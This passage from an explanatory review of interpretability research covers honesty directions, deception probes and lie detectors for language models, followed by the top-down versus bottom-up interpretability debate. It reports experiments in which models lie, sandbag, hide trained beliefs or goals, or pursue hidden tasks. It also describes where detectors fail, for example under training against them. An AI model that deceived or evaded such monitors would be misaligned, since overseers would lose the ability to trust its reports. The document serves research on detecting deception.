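1. Take a set of true scientific statements. Put each one after an instruction to be honest, and again after an instruction to be dishonest.
2. Run both versions through the model and record the vectors in a chosen layer at the statement's tokens.
3. Subtract the dishonest version's vector from the honest version's. The statement is the same in both, so much of its content cancels out.
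4. Use principal component analysis to find the main direction v of these differences.
5. Score new text by computing r · v, where r is the vector at each token.

Step 4 needs an adjustment because principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variation around the average. Suppose the differences alternate between (2, 0.3) and (2, −0.3). They share a large first coordinate, but only the second varies, so the analysis would return the wrong direction, (0, 1). Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every other difference, which gives (2, 0.3) and (−2, 0.3). These vary only along (1, 0). Some labelled examples are still needed to determine which end of that direction stands for honesty.

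The direction distinguished honest from dishonest instructions on new statements with over 90% accuracy. Zou and colleagues built a lie detector by adding up the scores from the middle 20 layers, where the readings were strongest. In one example, a model played a student deciding whether to lie to a teacher about a grade. The detector responded to the lie, but also to the mere topic of lying, in a remark that a higher grade "would raise suspicion".

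They also extracted a truthfulness direction and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The standard test takes the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. Zou and colleagues compared this with asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness and with reading truthfulness from its activations. The percentages of correct answers for three sizes of Llama 2 were:

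| Model size (parameters) | Highest-probability answer | Model's own ratings | Activations, three sets of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 |
| 13 billion | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 |
| 70 billion | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 |

Zou and colleagues concluded that the models often knew the right answer and were being dishonest. For the larger models, the ratings suggest another explanation, that misconceptions can be probable text because many people write them. Just asking the largest model about truthfulness closed most of the gap.

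Adding the honesty direction to the activations raised the standard score from 31.0% to 34.1% for the smallest model and from 35.9% to 42.4% for the middle one. A stronger method, which computes a new direction for each input from two contrasting prompts, raised the scores to 47.9% and 54.0%. Directly prompting the models to be more truthful did not help.

These experiments date from 2023, and researchers have since changed the method. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* uses the difference between class averages instead of the direction of greatest variation, because the latter may reflect superficial wording. Most newer lie detectors are probes trained on labelled examples. They still mostly read middle layers, so their results may not carry over to the output representation.

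### Deception probes

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety lab, trained a widely used probe on almost the same data. They fitted a logistic regression to the vectors at each token of the factual statements except the last five, and averaged its scores over a response. For Llama 3.3 70B, they took the vectors from layer 22 of 80.

They tested the probe in situations where a model has a reason to deceive. In one, a model playing a trading bot can act on an illegal tip, and its boss later asks whether it had inside information. Other tests covered role-play and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The probe's AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. They also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary ones.

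Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an error in how the released code set that threshold. The code used the scores of individual tokens, pooled across responses, instead of each response's average score. With the error corrected, detection on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

A probe's performance also depends heavily on its training prompts. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The best single probe improved the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because the researchers chose these probes after seeing the results.

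Cooney and colleagues then tested whether detectors that work on prompted lies also work on lies that a model has learned through training. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version, for example, acts as if it knows the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. They compared the Apollo probe with two other detectors. One is a probe on the model's answer to the question "did you lie?", and the other is a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for lies and for honest answers, is 0.5 by chance. The median results were:

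| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's AUC of 0.75 means that it would score a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time. Its balanced accuracy was still near chance because a threshold set on ordinary responses did not separate the two groups. A language model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the test set excluded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

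More training data and a larger probe seem to help a lot. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, and half of the conversations contain a falsehood. Nearly all the labels follow from the conversation itself or from well-known facts. For instance, an assistant might give a wrong answer and then say the answer was accurate. The strongest probe is a small transformer that reads six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model, at every token of the last question and answer.

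The most informative test used two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. The researchers had trained only one of them to have it, so the same words were a lie from that model and honest from the other. The probe distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.995. At a threshold set on its training distribution, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. Word patterns cannot explain this result, but the probe might be detecting the hidden goal instead of the lie about it, since the two models differ in both respects.

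Hollinsworth and colleagues also monitored agents that they had instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". This method had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Most of this misbehaviour is visible in the agent's actions, so the test is better evidence that probes are useful than that they detect belief.

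A false-alarm rate of 3% would be a serious problem if lies were rare. If one in 1,000 statements were a lie, a detector with the rates above would flag 940 lies and about 30,000 honest statements in every million, so only 3% of its alarms would be correct. Detectors can also lose accuracy when training optimises a model against them.

Developers already run probes in production, and Hollinsworth and colleagues describe designs that combine several layers or scan windows of tokens. But the Gemini probes mentioned earlier are used to detect misuse by users, so good results from such probes would not show that a developer can tell when its model is lying.

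### What does a truth direction track?

A probe can separate true from false statements without tracking what the model believes. True statements are often also the more probable ones, the ones the current character would accept, and the ones that follow the model's instructions. To separate these explanations, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests in which truth conflicts with each of the others:

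- In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes another wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- In the persona test, the model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- In the compliance test, the model must put its answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the correct answer appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]".

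They also had models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The probes had to distinguish the character's false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones. In a stricter version, both answers followed the same character prompt, so the prompt could not give away the label. Some of the AUCs for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Probe | Character, different prompts | Character, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona | Compliance |
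|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' direction | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Apollo, honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Apollo, role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false facts in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

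The first five probes differed in what they confused with truth, but all of them failed the compliance test. They ranked the wrong answer in the right brackets above the right answer in the wrong brackets. Even the probe trained only on plain facts did this, although its training examples included no instructions to lie.

The new probe also learned from facts, but some of its examples included an instruction to give the wrong answer. This separated truth from compliance and likelihood, so its perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising. Its score of 0.98 with the same character prompt is better evidence, because its training examples did not include such characters. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three special tests but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

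*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how the choice of training examples can make a truth probe score below chance. In a simple game, the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always equal, so a probe trained only on allies gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or the required answer. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe with an AUC of a for the truth has an AUC of 1 − a for the required answer. A probe that detects the required answer better than chance therefore scores below chance on the truth.

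Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B on the game until it gave a false answer to every test question from a rival. At the final layer, just before the answer, the probe trained only on allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same vectors, so the truth could still be read from them.

The experiment shows that the output representation still contained the truth in a linearly readable form, even though the first probe's scores were reversed. It doesn't show that the model had a belief about the bit, because the second probe had about twice as many training examples and may have read a copy of the bit in the prompt.

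A single model may have several truth directions, some more general than others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on one of five types of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. But the probes were barely better than chance, with an average AUC of about 0.55, on two kinds of lie: sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise, and lies told when the user expects falsehoods. A probe trained on all of these types together did well on each.

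To predict when a probe a would work on the data of another probe b, they used the similarity measure

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine between the directions explained 56%. Two probes can therefore point in quite different directions and still agree on real examples, because the vectors barely vary along many of the directions where the probes differ.

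The general direction did not work well for steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, moving activations along it lowered the probability of correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while moving them along most of the specific truth directions slightly raised it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific directions, and that only the specific directions affect the answer. If so, the general direction could be useful for detection even if the model doesn't use it as a single concept of truth.

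### The missing labels

To measure a lie detector's accuracy, researchers need examples they know are lies. Liars' Bench, a common test set, counts a reply as a lie if the model, when instructed to deceive, gets a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). This assumes that the model's belief does not change with the prompt.

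Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give reasons to doubt that assumption. When they told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. They think the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case the claim was not a lie. In more obviously fictional scenarios, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always worked.

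Fiction also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. When asked to play a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President, Gemini wrote stage directions about the agent's posture and voice. An author who writes a lying character isn't trying to deceive the reader, and Gemini may not have been either. A model can also give false answers by reflex. If researchers train it to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, it may do so without any belief about what Alice will think.

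Asking the model what it believes is an unreliable check. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about hidden traits that it did not have, it confessed to them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. For two Qwen models, the rate was at most 2.5%.

Indirect evidence is more convincing. When Cooney and colleagues asked the model that denied knowing the user's gender to translate a sentence whose French translation depends on the speaker's gender, it used the feminine forms. Across a range of such questions, the versions built on the newer Qwen model acted on the hidden belief 78% of the time.

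Even this approach is partly circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers can include a lie in the test only if they can show what the model believes, which is already a form of lie detection. The test therefore leaves out lies that no current method can expose, which are the ones a new detector would be most valuable for catching.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a lie. If a user tells a model to pretend to be a dishonest person and the model says something true, Ying and colleagues count the statement as a lie because the user expected a falsehood. Von Klinski and colleagues count a true statement as honest whatever character the model is playing, provided that the ordinary assistant would agree with it. A probe that always matched one definition would therefore misclassify these statements under the other.

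## Does knowing the representation amount to understanding the network?

A reliable lie detector would be useful even if nobody could explain how the model came to lie. Top-down researchers build such tools without first working out what the units and circuits do. Bottom-up researchers doubt that the tools can be trusted, or that building them shows we understand the network, until someone has worked that out.

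The readout is simple, so the disagreement is about how much we need to know about the many steps that turn the input into the output representation.

### Laws for large systems

In the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Andy Zou, the first author of *Representation Engineering*, compares networks to gases. A gas consists of particles that move chaotically under Newton's laws, but predicting its pressure P takes only one short equation:

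PV = nRT

Here V is the volume, T the temperature, n the amount of gas and R a constant. Zou's other example is the rule that a word's rank predicts its frequency in almost any language. Neither law requires tracking individual particles or speakers. Zou argues that neural networks are complex systems too, with features spread over many units, and hopes to find similarly general rules for their representations.

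*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) adds that full reverse engineering may be out of reach. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph of explanation in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could presumably do the same job. A short explanation would also leave out the rare cases where no simple rule works, which are often the dangerous ones. The essay cites a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding which parts of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, were involved in a single task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

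The gas analogy has a weakness. Physicists can derive the gas law by averaging over a vast number of interchangeable particles, so they know why it works and when it fails, for example in a very dense gas. The units of a trained network are not interchangeable, and Zou offers no equation for them. An honesty direction is a measurement whose accuracy varies between situations. The closest equivalent to a gas law may be the result that a perfect next-token predictor's final hidden state must determine the next-token probabilities, whatever circuits compute that state.

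The argument from size rules out a short explanation of everything a model does, but bottom-up researchers can explain one behaviour at a time. A concept direction is itself a heavily simplified summary that can miss rare cases. AI Frontiers also argues that single components explain little, since models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. But as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* points out, later components can partly compensate for attention heads that researchers switch off. A small effect from removing a component may therefore mean that the network has a backup, which only a study of the components would reveal.

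### What mechanisms might predict

*Understanding AI from the Inside* argues for bottom-up interpretability on safety grounds. Developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns, and they cannot reliably predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Behavioural tests can miss a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Proponents hope that knowing a model's mechanisms will make its behaviour easier to predict and control.

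Findings about a representation depend on the inputs researchers used to record it. Suppose one network adds numbers by carrying digits and another has memorised every sum in its training data. On those sums, their output representations could be identical, so every probe would give the same result for both. But someone who knew the mechanisms could tell which network would get a new sum right.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) report a similar failure in GPT-3. When they asked it to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. Still, they found this failure by asking another question, not by inspecting a circuit. To show that mechanisms predict behaviour better, bottom-up researchers would have to find such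 failures before ordinary testing does.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues also compared networks that produce the same output for every possible input. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness, so running it on every pixel produces a picture. Recording a single unit's activation on every pixel produces another picture, which shows everything that unit does.

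Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 pictures at a time. Visitors chose the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated them to make the next 15. The ancestors of one picture, a skull, first developed left-right symmetry, then came to resemble a face, and only later a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same calculation. They then trained a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. They used gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The trained network's picture looked identical to the original.

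The units differed between the two networks. In the evolved network, symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and the units formed only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the units' patterns were irregular and patchy, and symmetry appeared only in the output, after 12 layers.

Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In an evolved network that draws an apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing weights in the trained networks mostly produced meaningless distortions. They chose the published illustrations to show both kinds of network at their best, but the full set is also available.

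They call the trained network's representation fractured, because it computes the two halves of the skull separately, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others. They call the opposite unified and factored. They hypothesize that standard training tends to produce fractured, entangled representations in large models too.

The difference between the two skull networks doesn't matter for predicting their behaviour, because they give every pixel the same colour. The difference appears only when someone changes the networks. Kumar and colleagues therefore expect fracture to hinder further learning and tasks such as imagining a skull with a new expression. They also expect it to harm generalisation in large models, whose training data cannot cover every input.

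### How far does the skull result reach?

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network is just as orderly along directions other than its units. Its principal components were slightly more regular, but still far from the evolved network's patterns. The contrast also remained when they changed weights along random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes, and when they replaced the networks' unusual mixture of sine waves, bell curves and other functions with one that sets negative sums to zero.

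The objection to the choice of target is harder to dismiss. The skull is the output of a compact network that people had bred, so a compact and symmetrical way to draw it had to exist. The trained network was given only the finished picture, and its training did not reward it for having a mouth that could open. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many different skulls might give a different result.

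*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the breeding with vision-language models in place of human visitors. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the trained one, but it had no neat controls for the mouth or eyes. According to the paper, the comparison is also confounded by architecture, because the evolved networks grew their own while the trained ones had a fixed one.

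Architecture seems to matter. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the evolved network's wiring, randomised the other weights and trained them by gradient descent. Some units became symmetrical. They then started from a dense trained network and repeatedly removed units that closely resembled others in the same layer, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left more regular patterns.

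Do and colleagues scored the networks by disturbing each remaining weight and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. No weight passed this test with three standard pruning methods. Some weights passed with their own method, but the score for each picture peaked at one depth and fell quickly with more or fewer layers. So gradient descent can find more orderly solutions, though apparently only under narrow conditions. The experiments covered only simple layered networks.

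It is less clear that order helps a network learn. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) added a second, smaller network during training to compress the main network's activation patterns. The main network has to perform its task while keeping those patterns compressible. When it learned to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, its units became visibly more regular.

They also trained a small transformer on division modulo 97. Given x and y, it had to find the number z from 0 to 96 for which x and y × z leave the same remainder when divided by 97. On tasks like this, networks typically memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With weight decay alone, the median run took about 98,000 steps to solve new examples, compared with about 8,000 for the best version of the new method. But one version cut the time to 33,000 steps even when the compressing network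 kept its random initial weights and so learned nothing about regularity. Some of the benefit may therefore come from forcing activations through a narrow bottleneck.

For large language models, the evidence is mixed. GPT-4 answered the question about chickens correctly. Kumar and colleagues reply that this could reflect better coverage of such questions, with the model's representations still just as disordered. That is possible, but if a correct answer never counts against the hypothesis, behavioural tests can only support it. Evidence from inside the models would be more informative. Sheppard and colleagues cite studies that found orderly curves in language models' representations of days of the week, colours and counting. They also cite an 18.3% drop in GPT-5's ability to follow instructions after changes to the prompt that preserved its meaning. They suggest that models may represent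 common topics in an orderly way and rare ones in fragments.

### Large and small features

A study can also examine the right vector and still reach the wrong conclusion about a network. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to answer two questions about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one specific entry was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to answer both perfectly on new lists. Each question had its own linear readout, so both answers played the same role in the last step.

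The researchers then measured how much of the output representation each answer accounted for:

R² = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h‖²)

Here h is the vector minus its overall average, and ĥ is the best linear prediction of h from the answer alone. The easy answer explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the experiments.

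Such a gap is possible because a linear readout can undo differences in scale. Suppose h = (3a, b), where a and b are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The coordinates have variances of 9 and 1, so a accounts for 90% of the total variance, but a linear readout can recover both a and b exactly.

To confirm that the network used both answers, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average vectors for "yes" and "no" and moved the representations along it. They could reverse the network's easy answers without affecting the hard ones, and vice versa, but reversing the hard answers took much smaller changes. In the example above, moving h by 2 can turn b from +1 to −1, but the same move along the first coordinate only changes it from 3 to 1, which is still positive. Judging features by their variance therefore makes the hard one look unimportant, while judging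 them by the effect of moving every direction the same distance makes it look more important than the easy one.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. When the researchers trained the network on the hard question first, the gap shrank, but the easy answer still dominated. The rest arises because a network can compute a complicated answer in several ways, which leave different intermediate results in the vector. For example, it can compute whether exactly one of X and Y is true as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the network on the hard question first and also counted every pattern of that question's four inputs.

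Features that were rare in the training data also took up less of the representation than common ones of equal difficulty. But the easiest feature does not always take up the most. In one experiment with images, colour, the easiest property to learn, accounted for the most variance in plain convolutional networks. In residual networks, where each block adds its result to a running total, shape accounted for the most, although it was the hardest to learn.

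These results are a problem for any method that treats variance as a measure of importance. The first two principal components of the network's vectors formed two clusters, one for each answer to the easy question, and showed almost no sign of the hard question. Someone who saw only that plot would conclude that the network performs a trivial task. Representational similarity analysis was misleading in the same way. A network trained on both questions looked very similar to networks trained on the easy one and very different from those trained on the hard one. Networks trained only on several hard questions could even look less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy questions.

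Effective rank also depends on variance, and so do clusters based on distance. Reconstructing a feature that accounts for 5% of the variance lowers a sparse autoencoder's loss only slightly, so the autoencoder may represent that feature poorly. An ordinary linear probe is much less affected, and in these experiments it would have found both answers. The bias is therefore a problem with ranking features by size rather than with studying whole representations. A better ranking would compare how much the output changes when each feature takes another of its usual values.

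Lampinen and colleagues add an extreme case from cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The computation is meaningful, but the stored numbers look random to anyone without the key. A hidden layer could in principle be just as hard to read. An output representation could not hide the network's answer this way, because a linear readout has to extract it.

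### Are units the wrong level after all?

The bottom-up programme requires choosing which parts of a network to explain, and for years many researchers thought units were a poor choice. One early reason was a 2013 finding that random directions looked as meaningful as units. Superposition also gave them a theory of why units might mix unrelated concepts. Work from 2026 makes units look considerably better. Arora and colleagues found that feed-forward neurons in language models are as sparse a set of features as the features of sparse autoencoders, and they traced circuits using the neurons alone, without an autoencoder.

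In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. The estimate treats positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron could have one job when it is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, and still count as clean. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. That finding is compatible with a neuron contributing different concepts in different texts.

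Both results weaken the claim that units are the wrong level of analysis, but neither supports the simplest view, that every unit has one fixed meaning. They also provide little evidence about a language model's final hidden state, whose coordinates are partly arbitrary.

A neuron with one main function may still lack a full explanation. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue between researchers, one participant discusses a neuron active on French text. It might do something specific that is needed only in French. Language models have several such neurons, and they are very unlikely to all do the same thing.

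The dialogue also discusses a way to measure how complete an explanation is. Researchers replace a component with a simple program that does what the explanation claims, and calculate

share explained = (L_average − L_program) / (L_average − L_original)

where L_original is the model's loss with the component intact, L_program its loss with the program instead, and L_average its loss when the component always gives its average output. If these losses are 2.0, 2.5 and 4.0, the explanation accounts for 1.5/2.0 = 75%. For one attention head in GPT-2, which mainly stops the model from repeating earlier words, researchers explained 77% this way. A more specific explanation of the same head reached only 30% to 40%.

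One participant thinks an explanation of a large model needs to account for about 99% of what the model does, because by a similar measure over the whole model, GPT-2 gets most of the way to GPT-4's performance. An explanation of 90% of what GPT-4 does could therefore leave out everything that makes it more capable than older models, including whatever makes it dangerous. Another participant replies that the important differences may lie in a few crucial places, which researchers could study directly, and that replacing a component also disturbs the rest of the network in ways unrelated to the explanation.

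Clean units would not show whether a representation is fractured either. A network could have one neuron for counting bricks and another for counting apples, each easy to interpret, and still have no general ability to count. Sheppard and colleagues make the related point about Cammarata's result that describing a representation is different from judging whether it is good. Judging it requires looking at many units together.

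### Which questions need which level?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* proposes treating the level of explanation as a hypothesis. Researchers who find a unit that responds to a concept should check whether the rest of the layer carries the same information. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, scientists could still decode which task an animal was doing after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for the task. Researchers who find a pattern across a whole layer should check whether a few units can produce the behaviour on their own.

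An experiment on mice shows why both kinds of evidence can be necessary. Before a delayed movement, activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicts what the animal will do. Recordings alone could not show whether the two sides depend on each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. The experimenters needed the population's activity to define the plan, and they needed to silence parts of the population to learn what maintains it.

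The higher level can also be more stable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same during training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. Zou hopes for this kind of regularity, but researchers found this example by studying circuits.

Knowing the output representation is enough to answer some questions about a network. Whether a stored embedding reveals a patient's name depends on the vector and what an attacker can do with it, not on how the encoder computed it. The same is true of whether a search engine can tell two documents apart or a probe can flag a request. Mechanisms matter more for explaining why a model gave a particular answer, finding which weights to edit, and predicting what further training will disrupt.

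Research on the board game Othello has studied both what one type of network represents and how it computes it. Researchers trained a transformer only to predict legal moves, and found that its hidden representations contained the state of the board. Kumar and colleagues describe later work on how the network computes that state, which found that it had learned many local rules rather than one general rule for flipping pieces. One such rule applies only if someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. A probe can show that the network usually gets the board right, but predicting which unusual boards it will get wrong requires knowing these local rules.
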